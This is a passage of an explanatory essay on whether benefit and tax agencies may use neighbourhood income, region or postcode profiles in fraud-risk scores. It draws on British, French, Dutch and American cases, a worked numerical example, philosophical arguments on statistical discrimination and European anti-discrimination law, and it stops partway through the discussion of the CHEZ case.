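# Neighbourhood income and region in fraud-risk scoring: fairness, proxy discrimination and how to test for them

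## How a fraud-risk score uses where a person lives

A fraud-risk score is a number used to rank people by the estimated chance that a check on them will find fraud or error. Benefit agencies, tax offices, insurers and banks use these scores because they can check only a small share of the people they deal with. A check is any investigation that a score can trigger, from a request for payslips to a home visit. Some scores use only what the organisation knows about the person, such as earnings, savings and earlier claims. Others include an area feature, which describes the place where the person lives rather than the person. Examples are the average income of the neighbourhood, the region and a statistical profile of the postcode.

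Area features are controversial because poor people tend to live near other poor people, and ethnic minorities in many countries live disproportionately in poor districts. An agency that adds risk points for living in a poor neighbourhood may find more cases per hundred checks, but it may also end up investigating mostly poor people and minorities.

An overpayment is money that an agency paid to someone who was not entitled to it, whether through error or fraud. Fraud also requires intent. In *Code and Consequences*, an article on American welfare programmes, Gilman (2026) argues that before the pandemic most "fraud" came from honest mistakes under complicated rules, or from theft by insiders such as caseworkers.

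A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids unequal treatment. The list differs by country, and British law has nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Place of residence is not among them. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic the score does not openly use, and proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of a protected group through a proxy. Lawyers also distinguish direct discrimination, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The nearest American term for indirect discrimination is "disparate impact".

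### From old files to a cut-off

A developer builds a score from claims that the agency's staff have already checked. For each claim the developer needs to know what the check found, and what the agency knew before the check began. The developer then fits a weight to each input, choosing the weights so that the claims where a check found something come out high and the others low. In its simplest form the score is a sum:

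score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an input, such as the number of children, the average income of the neighbourhood, or whether the person has claimed before (1 if so, 0 if not), and each w is the weight on that input. More complex methods let the effect of one input depend on the others. Either way, the output is one number per person, which the agency calculates for claims that nobody has checked yet.

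Such a score can predict only what staff recorded in the old files. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, scores everyone who receives Housing Benefit, a payment towards rent. Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020), the score estimates the chance that a claimant's circumstances have changed, such as through a pay rise the claimant forgot to report, a partner the claimant lied about, or a fall in income that entitles the claimant to more. A high score is therefore not an estimate of dishonesty. The old files also cover only people whom somebody chose to check, which causes a separate problem.

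Who gets checked depends on the budget as well as the risk ranking. From April 2020 DWP sent every council a monthly file of its claims in order of risk score and marked the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country. Councils had to carry out a Full Case Review on these, in which the claimant supplies all details and evidence again. DWP had secured about £8.6 million, enough for 400,000 reviews at £21.43 each, so the cut-off fell at the 400,000th claim. With money for only 300,000 reviews, 100,000 of these claimants would not have been selected, though their circumstances would have been the same.

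The share of reviews that lead to a change at each risk level shows how well the score ranks claims. In DWP's pilot with 16 councils, 64% of reviews of high-risk claims changed the claimant's entitlement, against 22% for medium-risk claims. The share was much lower in ordinary use. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, a web report by the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, says 34% of reviews changed a payment. (The report gives the pilot figure as 68% and describes it as overpayments, while DWP's own figure counts any change.) It estimates that almost 380,000 people who were receiving the right amount were selected for review over three years, 200,000 more than DWP had expected from the pilot. The quota may explain part of the drop. Councils had a fixed number of reviews to do each year and could skip claims they had reviewed in the past twelve months, so they moved steadily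 down the list to lower scores.

Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), the ministry now funds a review of nearly every standard pension-age claim, at £30.13 each. It still sends councils a risk score for every claim, but they no longer have to review claims in that order. When an agency checks everyone in a group, the score affects only who goes first, so an area feature has a substantial effect on people only when the agency checks some of them and not others.

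### The kinds of area feature

The neighbourhood income in a claimant's file is an average that a statistics office publishes for each small area. The agency looks it up from the claimant's address, so everyone in the area gets the same value, whatever they earn. Region works the same way on a coarser scale, with a category such as a province or a city that hundreds of thousands of people may share.

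A postcode profile takes more work to make. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes one that sorts the country's smallest census areas into types. Gale, Singleton and colleagues explain how they built it in *Creating the 2011 Area Classification for Output Areas (2011 OAC)*. They started with 167 variables from the 2011 census, reduced them to 60, and grouped the areas using k-means clustering. This method starts with a set number of randomly placed centres, assigns each area to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its areas, and repeats until no area changes cluster. Because the result depends on the random start, the team ran the procedure 10,000 times and kept the tightest clusters. The final classification has 8 "supergroups", which divide into 26 groups and 76 subgroups.

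The 60 variables used to draw the clusters include residents' ethnic background, country of birth and ability to speak English, so the profile includes information about ethnicity from the start. Gale and colleagues designed the clusters as a general-purpose description of places, with retailers, health services and local government among the intended users. They did not use fraud to draw the clusters, so the developer of a fraud score has to find any link between a profile and overpayments afterwards.

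*Data Scores as Governance*, a study of data analytics in British public services, found that public bodies made prominent use of Mosaic, a commercial product from the credit reference agency Experian that sorts people by the type of area they live in. The study describes Mosaic as a way to analyse populations, which does not show that anyone used it to score claimants.

An agency can also use area to decide whom to score. The Dutch government did this with SyRI, a system that combined several agencies' records to look for welfare fraud. Gilman cites research finding that SyRI targeted "areas with high proportions of low-income residents, migrants and ethnic minorities". Under such a design, people who live elsewhere are never scored, even if their files look suspicious.

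Agencies like area features because they are cheap, always available and often correlated with past findings. Anyone may use the ONS classification without paying for a licence. A person who asks for help with rent has to give an address, while income records may be late and a first-time applicant has no history. The correlation arises either because overpayments cluster in certain places or because earlier checks did. Area features are least useful against organised crime. Gilman reports that criminal syndicates, often using stolen identities, took much of the $100 to $135 billion that fraudsters stole from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, and the address on such a claim reveals little about the thief.

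### The tool that Xantura sold to councils

Risk-based verification is a real example of scoring that uses a postcode profile. British councils adopted it to decide how much proof to demand from people who apply for Housing Benefit or for help with council tax, the local property tax. Private firms, including the credit reference agency TransUnion and the data firm Xantura, supplied the software. Big Brother Watch reports that one council in three used it at one time. Big Brother Watch (2021) had earlier put the number at over 50 councils and 540,000 applicants. The applicant figure is an estimate based on the number of Housing Benefit recipients in those councils' areas.

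Big Brother Watch obtained some of the inputs to Xantura's model:

- the council tax band of the home
- the number of children, and whether the applicant has a partner
- gender and age
- the amount of sick pay received
- whether the applicant has claimed before
- a postcode profile drawn up by the ONS

Xantura set the weights, kept them secret and added up the results. Three of the profile names that Big Brother Watch lists are names of supergroups in the ONS classification. "Ethnicity Central" areas have many non-white residents, young adults and people renting flats. "Multicultural Metropolitan" areas are ethnically mixed, with fewer residents born in the UK and above-average unemployment. "Hard-Pressed Living" areas have social housing, fewer people with higher qualifications and an above-average share of white residents.

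The list shows that the profile went into the score, but without the weights, nobody outside the firm can tell whether "Ethnicity Central" raised a score, lowered it or barely moved it. Xantura also gave councils short portraits of typical applicants at each risk level, and these do not mention ethnicity or neighbourhood. The low-risk portrait is of single men under 25 who are out of work, and the high-risk one is of couples between 35 and 54, often with a previous claim. Because the profile was made partly from ethnicity data, councils using the tool had good reason to ask the supplier how it affected scores.

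Cherwell District Council, in Oxfordshire, runs a tool of the same type. In its *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025), officials told councillors that age is the only protected characteristic in the model. That answer covers only what a model uses openly, so the owner of a score that contained the "Ethnicity Central" label could give the same assurance. In the council's earlier *Equality Impact Assessment Risk Based Verification* (2024), an official ticked "no impact" for all nine protected characteristics, including age, and for "areas of deprivation", and left the explanation columns blank. The committee has since approved the 2026/27 policy, according to the council's *Agenda and decisions*.

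The cut-offs in risk-based verification also come from quotas. DWP suggests that about 55% of claims should be rated low risk, 25% medium and 20% high. A council that kept to those shares would rate a fifth of its applicants high risk even if they were unusually honest. Staff can raise a score that looks wrong in some circumstances but cannot lower it, so their corrections can only increase the number of people under suspicion.

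Many councils have stopped using the tool, mostly for reasons other than fairness, as far as the record shows. About 30 dropped it in the four years before 2021, some after finding that most of the predicted savings had not yet appeared. Gedling Borough Council cancelled its policy after the supplier announced that it would end the service in October 2021. Universal Credit, a national benefit, was replacing Housing Benefit for people of working age, which left too few new claims for the product to be profitable.

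### What a check costs the person checked

Under risk-based verification, a council might ask an applicant with a low score for copies of documents. It asked those with high scores for originals, and might follow up with phone calls and a home visit. One woman on Housing Benefit in the London borough of Brent learned through a formal data request that the council had rated her medium risk. She told Big Brother Watch that an assessor had made her account for every entry on her bank statements, and that it left her feeling like a criminal. This is one testimony, collected by campaigners, and she could only guess that the score lay behind the questions, because councils do not tell applicants their scores.

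A Full Case Review puts a claimant's benefit at risk. Test Valley Borough Council tells claimants in its 2026/27 notice, *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, that selection does not imply suspicion, but that it will suspend the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within one month. Big Brother Watch reports that thousands of people have had their benefit suspended or ended for not answering in time. Some were presumably no longer entitled, but others may have been ill or never received the letter, and they still had rent to pay. DWP's figure of 57 minutes per review covers the council's work, including debt collection and appeals, but not the claimant's.

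Cherwell District Council points out that, without the score, every applicant would have to provide the full set of documents and everyone would wait longer for a decision. Scoring spares the low-risk majority this, and the rest provide roughly what the council would otherwise require of everyone. This argument holds for new claims, which need some verification anyway, but not for reviews of claims already in payment, where most people would otherwise not be checked at all.

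The worst harms in this field came from agencies that accused people without having anyone check the cases. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS, which compared records from different sources and treated discrepancies as fraud. Gilman recounts that the state accused over 40,000 people in two years with no human involvement, that an audit later found 93% of the accusations wrong, and that more than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy. She describes MiDAS as following simple rules, unlike the Dutch systems, which tried to predict what type of person commits fraud. A wrong score does less damage if it only prompts an investigation, provided that the investigator actually examines the case.

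### A worked example

A hypothetical agency pays benefits to 100,000 people and can make 5,000 checks a year. Group A, an ethnic minority, makes up 20,000 of the claimants, and group B makes up the other 80,000. In poor neighbourhoods 10% of claimants are overpaid, compared with 5% elsewhere. Within each type of neighbourhood, the two groups have the same overpayment rate.

| | Group A | Group B | All claimants | Overpayments |
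|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhoods | 12,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 (10%) |
| Other neighbourhoods | 8,000 | 62,000 | 70,000 | 3,500 (5%) |
| Total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 6,500 (6.5%) |

The percentages in the last column are base rates, meaning the share of each group that really has an overpayment or has committed fraud. In practice, an agency does not know its base rates, but it can estimate them by checking people chosen at random. For simplicity, every check in the example finds the overpayment if there is one.

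If the agency makes all 5,000 checks at random, it will find overpayments in about 6.5% of them, or 325 cases. Now suppose it builds a score with a single input, whether the claimant lives in a poor neighbourhood. The score is 0.10 for the 30,000 claimants who do and 0.05 for the other 70,000. The 30,000 are tied for the highest score, so the agency picks 5,000 of them at random to check and finds overpayments in 10%, or 500 cases. Using only a list of addresses, it finds 175 more overpayments, or 54% more, with the same number of checks.

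The hit rate, also called precision, is the share of checks that find something. It is 6.5% for the random checks and 10% for the checks in poor neighbourhoods. For a given group, the selection rate is the share of members whom the agency picks for a check, the false positive rate is the share of correctly paid or honest members whom it picks, and recall is the share of real cases that the checks catch. An agency defending a score is most likely to quote the hit rate, which doesn't show who gets checked. In this example, the checks fall disproportionately on group A.

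## Is it fair to investigate people because of where they live?

When the agency in the worked example sends all its checks to poor neighbourhoods, it finds more overpayments, but nine in ten of the people it checks have nothing wrong with their claims. Philosophers and economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating someone differently because of an average for a group they belong to, even when the average is accurate. Almost everyone accepts some of it, but people disagree about which averages an organisation may use and what it may do to people based on them.

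### The case for using the area

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, defended judging people by generalisations about their group in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he presents insurers as a model. They set a driver's premium by the record of similar drivers, and most people put up with this as a fact of life.

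Critics usually answer that investigators should look at evidence about the individual, not at where the person lives. Schauer replies in *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of his book, that all evidence is ultimately statistical. He discusses the case of Betty Smith, a Massachusetts driver who was forced off the road by a bus one night in 1941. She couldn't identify the bus, but she could show that only one company had a licence to run buses on that route. The court rejected her claim for lack of "direct" evidence. Schauer thinks the same court would almost certainly have let a jury hear her case if she had claimed to read the company's name on the bus from 300 feet away, in fog and without her glasses. Yet that testimony would also rest on generalisation, because a witness recognises a bus from shapes and sounds that turned out to be buses before.

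The same is true of caseworkers' hunches. Suppose a caseworker in the worked example correctly judges 80% of claims that contain an overpayment and 80% of those that don't. If the caseworker finds a claim suspicious, the chance that it contains an overpayment is 17% in most neighbourhoods but 31% in a poor one, because overpayments are twice as common there. A caseworker who ignores the address will treat the two claims as equally suspicious, and so will underestimate the chance of an overpayment in the poor neighbourhood and overestimate it elsewhere.

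The realistic alternative to a score is often an official's discretion, which also relies on generalisations, and nobody can inspect those. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the Dutch government presented its fraud system for childcare benefits as a way to replace caseworkers' judgement with objective scoring. He argues that such systems often build the bias in rather than remove it. That doesn't refute Schauer, who claims only that generalisations can be more accurate than individual judgement. The agency has to find out whether a given score is more accurate.

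Defenders also say that better targeting spares honest people. This is true in the worked example, but how many it spares depends on whether the agency makes fewer checks. Random checks find 325 overpayments and disturb 4,675 people who were receiving the right amount. With the area score, the agency could find the same 325 overpayments in 3,250 checks and disturb only 2,925 such people. If it keeps making 5,000 checks, as agencies with a fixed budget tend to do, it finds 500 overpayments but still disturbs 4,500 people who were receiving the right amount.

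The remaining argument is that fraud takes money from the poor. Gilman, a critic of fraud-detection algorithms, accepts that governments are responsible for the integrity of their spending. She describes a scheme in Minnesota in which criminals stole from food, housing and other welfare programmes. The federal government then used the scandal to justify freezing child care and welfare funding in other, unconnected states, so poor families were harmed by both the theft and the freeze. But area features are bad at finding organised crime of this kind, so the case supports looking for fraud more than it supports using postcodes to find it.

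Schauer does not say that a statistic can settle a case, and he leaves open a puzzle from the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In the puzzle, 1,000 people watch a rodeo that has sold only 499 tickets. Any spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, which is enough to meet the civil standard of proof, yet Cohen thought it would be profoundly unjust to make a randomly chosen spectator pay. An agency that uses a score to trigger a check avoids this problem, because it is only asking some of the spectators to show their tickets. Stopping payments on the score alone would be like making a spectator pay without checking for a ticket.

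### Judging people by their neighbours

A claimant who has reported every change of circumstances on time may be investigated because neighbours have not. The claimant can change the area feature only by moving house. Many people feel that this fails to treat the claimant as an individual.

A right to individual treatment can't rule out every generalisation. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, points out that every selection sorts people into groups. Nobody objects when a university rejects everyone who didn't finish high school, or when a choir turns away the tone-deaf. Shin concludes that in American law the right protects people only against inferences from a short list of traits, such as race and sex. His example is a pension scheme that charged women more because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1978,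 holding that "even a true generalization about the class" didn't justify the higher charge. Place of residence isn't on the list, so on Shin's reading, residents of a poor neighbourhood have this complaint only if the agency uses their address to infer their race.

That may describe the law correctly, but the original complaint wasn't a legal one, and philosophers have tried to explain what remains of it. The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that you treat someone as an individual when you use all the relevant information you can reasonably get, statistical or not. Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher at Harvard, ties the idea to autonomy instead. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argues that the duty to treat people this way allows generalising from evidence but requires respect for their autonomy. Roughly, the decision-maker has to give proper weight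 to how people have conducted their lives, and must not treat their choices as if their group had made them.

Both proposals make a vague complaint specific enough for an agency to act on. The score in the worked example fails under either one, because it uses only the neighbourhood and ignores years of accurate reporting. A score mostly passes if it includes the claimant's own record and gives it enough weight to outweigh a high-risk address. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss the further difficulty that evidence people regard as individualised often rests on generalisations too. A record of late reporting, for example, predicts overpayments only because people who have reported late tend to do so again. Still, late reporting is something the claimant did, unlike the neighbours' income, so I think the objection has more force against area features than against most other inputs, and least force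 where the score already uses everything the agency knows about the person.

### Using the effects of past injustice

Even a score that was right about every claimant might be objectionable because of how people came to live where they do. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that we have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. By her definition, an actor compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off.

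Hellman's clearest case is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more, and the abuse will also cost her money. In another case, Aliyah went to an underfunded school in a poor neighbourhood, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. The employer is reacting only to the result of the unjust funding, but Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility for deepening the harm.

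Area features fit what Hellman calls the indirect case, where an input predicts the outcome and a protected group has more of that input because of past injustice. Suppose group A lives disproportionately in poor neighbourhoods because landlords and lenders discriminated against it for decades. An agency that adds points for those neighbourhoods is using the result of that discrimination as a reason to investigate people in group A. The agency will rarely know for certain why group A lives there, but Hellman argues that the best available evidence is enough to give it a reason not to add the points, and that this reason gets stronger as the evidence does.

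She calls the claim "relatively modest" because other reasons can outweigh this one, as when someone leaves an abusive partner who was also once a victim of abuse. She also admits that it may matter only for candidates who fall just short. And she notes that an insurer who refuses to charge abuse victims more may lose customers to its rivals, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. Insurers and banks can use the same excuse for area features, but a benefit agency or a tax office can't, because it has no rivals.

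The most thorough reply is Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), which distinguishes using an injustice from using its effects. Suppose a state uses a test of violent personality to decide on early release from prison, and one prisoner scores badly because of childhood abuse. The state would want to know about violent tendencies even in a world without child abuse, so it isn't exploiting the abuse. In Eidelson's view, it owes this prisoner just what it owes anyone else who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for it. Hellman disagrees, and has suggested that the two may simply have different intuitions.

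Whether Eidelson's reply applies to neighbourhood income depends on why income predicts overpayments. If low-income neighbourhoods have more overpayments because people there have irregular earnings and claim complicated benefits, the feature would be useful without any history of discrimination, and his reply works. But if the feature is useful only because segregation has concentrated a disadvantaged group in certain districts, the agency is making use of the segregation itself. An agency can't tell which explanation is right from the correlation alone.

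In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks a simpler duty explains our reactions to Hellman's cases better: we should avoid doing further harm to those whom injustice has already left worse off than others. He adds that a duty to keep ourselves from being implicated in injustice may also play a part. For Hellman, it matters which facts the score uses. Under the simpler duty, an agency should look at how much harm its checks do and who suffers it, so deleting the area feature achieves nothing if the remaining inputs lead investigators to the same households. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson similarly argues that, in predicting crime, excluding inputs that correlate closely with race is superficial at best, because all prediction projects the past forward.

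Eidelson still objects to accurate scores when they produce what he calls patterned inequality, where disadvantage follows a visible line such as race. He argues that the pattern itself does damage because employers and officials learn to read the trait as a sign of risk, members of the group adapt to the treatment they expect, and the original correlation gets stronger. He also explains that honest members of a disadvantaged group are treated worse even under a well-made score because they share more of the characteristics associated with the bad outcome. The score in the worked example picks 10% of group A for a check and under 4% of group B. If that goes on for years, caseworkers will keep seeing group A overrepresented among the people they check.

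This seems to me the better objection for an agency to worry about, because it needs no theory of how people came to live where they do. But it depends on consequences, so evidence about consequences can defeat it, as Eidelson acknowledges. His example is a bank that relaxes its lending rules to reach more Black borrowers, many of whom then default and lose their homes. Not checking families could also harm them. A mistake caught after two months leaves a family with a much smaller debt than one caught after two years, so the families the agency never checks may be worse off.

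### What honest residents pay

As defenders say, the area score slightly reduces the total number of honest people the agency checks, but it also concentrates those checks in poor neighbourhoods. With random checks, a correctly paid claimant has a 5% chance of being checked each year wherever they live. With the area score, the chance is 16.7% in a poor neighbourhood and zero elsewhere. Even if the agency cut back to the 3,250 checks it needs to match the yield of random checks, the chance in a poor neighbourhood would be 10.8%, more than double the chance under random checks.

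The gap widens over time if the agency draws new names every year. A claimant who stays in a poor neighbourhood for five years then has a 60% chance of at least one check and about a 20% chance of two or more, compared with 23% and about 2% under random checks.

La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* examines two scores that the CAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, used between 2010 and 2018. The French digital rights group had obtained the code for both. Low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit all raised a claimant's score. So, apparently, did living in a "disadvantaged" neighbourhood. (The CAF seems to have hidden that variable in the released code but mentioned it in correspondence with the body that oversees access to documents.) The group then calculated scores for invented families with two children. A well-off family started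 near zero, so a house move, a separation or a death in the family wouldn't lead to a check. A family on the minimum income started so high that any one of these was likely to push it over the threshold. These are simulations by campaigners who had to make many assumptions, but they show how a neighbourhood variable can do harm without triggering a check by itself, by raising a family's score enough that an ordinary misfortune triggers one.

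Investigation also carries a stigma. Gilman describes how intrusive surveillance demoralised American welfare recipients and how an accusation of fraud can affect people for life. After Michigan falsely accused people of fraud, some could not get houses or jobs because their credit scores had been damaged. Neighbours who see an investigator at the door may mistake a routine check for an accusation.

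The best reply is that the agency controls most of these burdens. Schauer observes that tax officials rarely carry out partial audits, so they can't give someone with a 10% risk a tenth of an audit. Benefit agencies have more flexibility because some of their checks are much lighter than others. They can start with a light check, keep paying benefits while it goes on, and leave people alone for some years if they find nothing. If the agency in the example never repeated a check until it had checked everyone, it would check each claimant in the poor neighbourhoods once every six years. That would solve the problem of repeated checks, but not the feeling that investigators only ever come to this part of town.

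### How targeting can increase fraud

The objections so far accept that targeting reduces fraud, but Bernard Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* that it doesn't always. He starts from the economists' assumption that people offend less when they are more likely to be caught. An agency with a fixed number of checks can check one group more only by checking everyone else less. A group's elasticity is the percentage by which its offending falls when enforcement rises by one per cent. If the targeted group has a lower elasticity than everyone else, total fraud can rise.

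In the worked example, suppose that every overpayment is deliberate fraud and that claimants know roughly how likely they are to be checked. Random checks give everyone a 5% chance to start with. In poor neighbourhoods, each extra percentage point of checking lowers the fraud rate by 0.1 points. Elsewhere people are more cautious, and each extra point lowers it by 0.3 points. These numbers are invented.

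| Where the 5,000 checks go | Fraud in poor neighbourhoods | Fraud elsewhere | Total fraud | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,000 | 3,500 | 6,500 | 325 |
| Only poor neighbourhoods | 2,650 | 4,550 | 7,200 | 442 |
| Only other neighbourhoods | 3,150 | 3,050 | 6,200 | 218 |

When the agency moves all its checks to poor neighbourhoods, the chance of a check there rises by 11.7 percentage points, so the fraud rate falls from 10% to 8.8%. Elsewhere, the chance of a check falls from 5% to zero, and the fraud rate rises from 5% to 6.5%. The agency catches 117 more cases than it did with random checks and reports a success, although there are 700 more cases of fraud overall. In this example, the policy that reduces fraud the most also catches the fewest people.

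In this example, targeting poor neighbourhoods raises total fraud only if the elasticity elsewhere is more than double that in poor neighbourhoods. In the table it is six times as high. The threshold is double because elasticity measures percentage changes, and a 1% fall in a 10% fraud rate prevents twice as much fraud per claimant as a 1% fall in a 5% rate. If the two elasticities were equal, targeting poor neighbourhoods would reduce fraud.

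Poor claimants may be less responsive to the chance of a check, but the evidence is thin. Eidelson quotes the philosopher Christopher Lewis, who argues that people have stronger incentives to steal or con where regular work is scarce. If so, a higher chance of a check might deter them less than it would someone with a job to lose. This is plausible, but it's a guess about benefit fraud, and Harcourt was writing mainly about policing. *Against Prediction* concedes that data on police searches contain no measure of elasticity. Reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from this gap. The sociologist Peter Moskos finds the argument intriguing "more as theory than as practice". The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the burden of proof now lies with the people who want to profile, since in every controversial case nobody knows the elasticities and there is no reason to think that profiling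 helps.

Davidovitch and Ben-Haim (2008), in *Profiling for crime reduction under severely uncertain elasticities*, use data on drivers who run red lights to look for enforcement plans that keep total offending acceptably low even if the estimates of how people respond to enforcement (elasticities) are badly wrong, rather than plans that would be best if those estimates were right. For a benefit agency, that would be an argument for keeping a reasonable number of checks everywhere.

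The other reply to Harcourt is that claimants don't know who gets checked, so they can't respond. Agencies are badly placed to make this argument. When the CAF resisted releasing its code, it said that fraudsters who knew the criteria could tailor their files to them. If people who want to cheat would adapt to the criteria, they would also adapt to hearing that nobody checks their part of town, and they could hear that without seeing the code.

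In *Minority Report* (2011), a blog post, Harcourt argues that even if punishment doesn't change behaviour, profiling still falls disproportionately on the profiled group and damages its members' work and family lives. Much the same applies to people who make honest mistakes, since no amount of checking can deter them.

### Questions to keep apart

Arguments about area features often go wrong because the two sides have different practices in mind.

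People who dislike being judged on their neighbours' income should prefer a score that uses the claimant's own income, which at least describes the claimant, who can correct it if it's wrong. Hellman's objection, that a score can add to past injustice, applies to both kinds of income. In one of her examples, a lender replaces an applicant's salary with credit history, health and marital status, and she points out that racial discrimination may have shaped all of these too. A tax office that looked harder at the richest neighbourhoods wouldn't be adding to anyone's past injustice, but an honest resident there could still complain about being judged on the neighbours' income.

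Region and neighbourhood also raise different problems. A province has both rich and poor residents, so a regional label is weak evidence about any one of them, and it carries less stigma than a label for a single estate. But differences between regions may come from the agency itself. If the office in one province explains the rules badly, its claimants will make more mistakes, and a score that uses region will lead to more checks on them because of the agency's failure.

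The purpose of the contact matters as much as the inputs to the score. An agency can use the same prediction to send an investigator or to send someone who helps with the form. La Quadrature du Net argues that welfare fraud is marginal compared with the number of people who never claim what they are entitled to, so a score that identifies struggling neighbourhoods could also be used to reach those people. Most of the objections above are much weaker when the agency is offering something people want. Being singled out for help can still be patronising, and residents will want to be sure that the helper isn't also collecting evidence.

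Finally, a fraud-risk score can flag people for mistakes rather than fraud. According to La Quadrature du Net, the CAF promoted its score as a tool against fraud but designed it to find overpayments, which are more numerous and easier to detect because nobody has to prove intent. Most overpayments come from unintentional errors, concentrated among people on minimum benefits, which have the most complicated rules. One of the agency's own anti-fraud directors wrote that "it is the social benefits themselves that generate the risk". If that's right, a high score for a poor neighbourhood partly measures how hard the benefits are to understand. An agency can fairly ask for its money back in such cases, but penalties are much harder to justify. According to Gilman, Michigan's system came with penalties of 400%. Simpler rules might also prevent more overpayments than any score would find.

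### What an agency would have to show

These positions ask for different evidence, and an agency that has satisfied one of them may have nothing to say to the others.

- Schauer's position asks for the least. The agency has to show that the area feature is accurate, and that with it the checks find more than they would if caseworkers or chance did the choosing. If the agency also claims to be sparing honest people, it should be making fewer checks.
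- Someone who cares about treating people as individuals will want to see that the score uses the claimant's own record, that the area still adds something once it does, and that a long history of correct claims can cancel out a bad address.
- Hellman would want the agency to have asked why overpayments are more common in these places and why some groups are more likely to live there. If past discrimination is a plausible part of the answer, the gain from the feature has to be large enough to outweigh it. A few extra cases per thousand checks would probably not do.
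- For Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson, the inputs matter less than the results. The agency needs to know which groups will get the checks, debts and penalties, how much a check costs someone who has done nothing wrong, and whether it can bring that cost down.
- Harcourt would not accept the number of cases caught as evidence at all. The agency would have to show that total fraud fell, in the neighbourhoods it stopped watching as well as those it watched. It can find out only by making random checks in both, before and after the change.

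## What the law says about selecting people by area or poverty

An organisation with a good ethical case for using an area feature may still lose in court. The defence it would need depends mostly on whether the law forbids unequal treatment based on address or poverty, or only on characteristics an address can reveal, such as ethnicity. French law forbids discrimination based on address or poverty. Almost everywhere else, a claimant has to show that the area feature is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

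### Is area or poverty protected?

France's anti-discrimination law of 27 May 2008 has one of the longest lists of protected grounds in Europe. Parliament added place of residence in 2014, partly because employers were rejecting applicants who lived on certain estates. In 2016, after a campaign by the anti-poverty charity ATD Quart Monde, it added vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation. A French agency therefore can't defend a score by saying that it uses only addresses. A white pensioner on a poor estate can complain about the use of their address without alleging ethnic discrimination.

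The feature may still be legal. According to *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), by Caf, the French family benefits fund, an organisation may use a listed ground if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are necessary and appropriate. Caf dropped the address from its new score because nothing in the benefit rules could explain why an address would make an overpayment more likely, other things being equal. That standard is stricter than the statute, which doesn't require the explanation to come from the benefit rules.

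European Union directives don't list neighbourhood or poverty as protected grounds. They prohibit discrimination by ethnic origin and sex in areas such as social security and services, and discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights adds "social origin" and "property", which come closer to poverty, but it binds national governments only when they are implementing EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also covers the UK, has an open-ended list of protected grounds. In *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that place of residence can count as a protected "status" under the Convention. British pensioners had brought the case because the UK didn't raise their pensions after they moved abroad, and they lost.

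Neither area nor poverty is a protected characteristic in Britain. The closest provision is the socio-economic duty in section 1 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires a public body making strategic decisions to have due regard to the desirability of reducing inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty has applied to devolved bodies such as councils in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021. Successive governments did not bring it into force in England. Labour promised in 2024 to do so, so an English council should check the current position before adopting a score.

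The duty is weak even where it applies. A Welsh council that wanted to use a postcode profile would have to consider the effect on poor residents, but it could then go ahead. A resident could ask a court to review the decision but couldn't sue for damages for a breach of the duty.

American constitutional law protects poor people even less. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), families in a poor Texas school district challenged a funding system based on local property taxes, which left their schools with much less money than those in richer districts. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, declining to treat wealth as a suspect ground like race. A government that sorts people by neighbourhood income therefore needs only a rational reason, such as a higher rate of overpayments.

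### How a rule about places becomes ethnic discrimination

The main European law on proxies is the Race Equality Directive of 2000. It covers social security, social benefits, and goods and services, so benefit agencies, banks and insurers must comply with it. The directive less clearly covers tax audits. Direct discrimination by ethnic origin is almost never lawful under the directive, but an organisation can justify indirect discrimination, so it matters a great deal which of the two a court finds.

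The case closest to fraud checks is *CHEZ* (C-83/14), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in July 2015. In 1999 and 2000, a Bulgarian electricity company put every meter in a mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa on concrete pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, while meters in other districts were no higher than 1.7 metres. The company said people there had been tampering with meters and tapping the grid. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, couldn't read her meter and believed the company was overcharging her.

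The judges first held that Nikolova could rely on the directive even if she wasn't Roma herself, because the measure disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. They then told the Bulgarian court what to look at when deciding whether the company had discriminated directly:

- The company had raised the meters only in districts known to be mostly Roma.
- It had said that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, which suggested that it was acting on a stereotype.
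- It hadn't produced evidence of the damage, on the ground that everyone knew about it.
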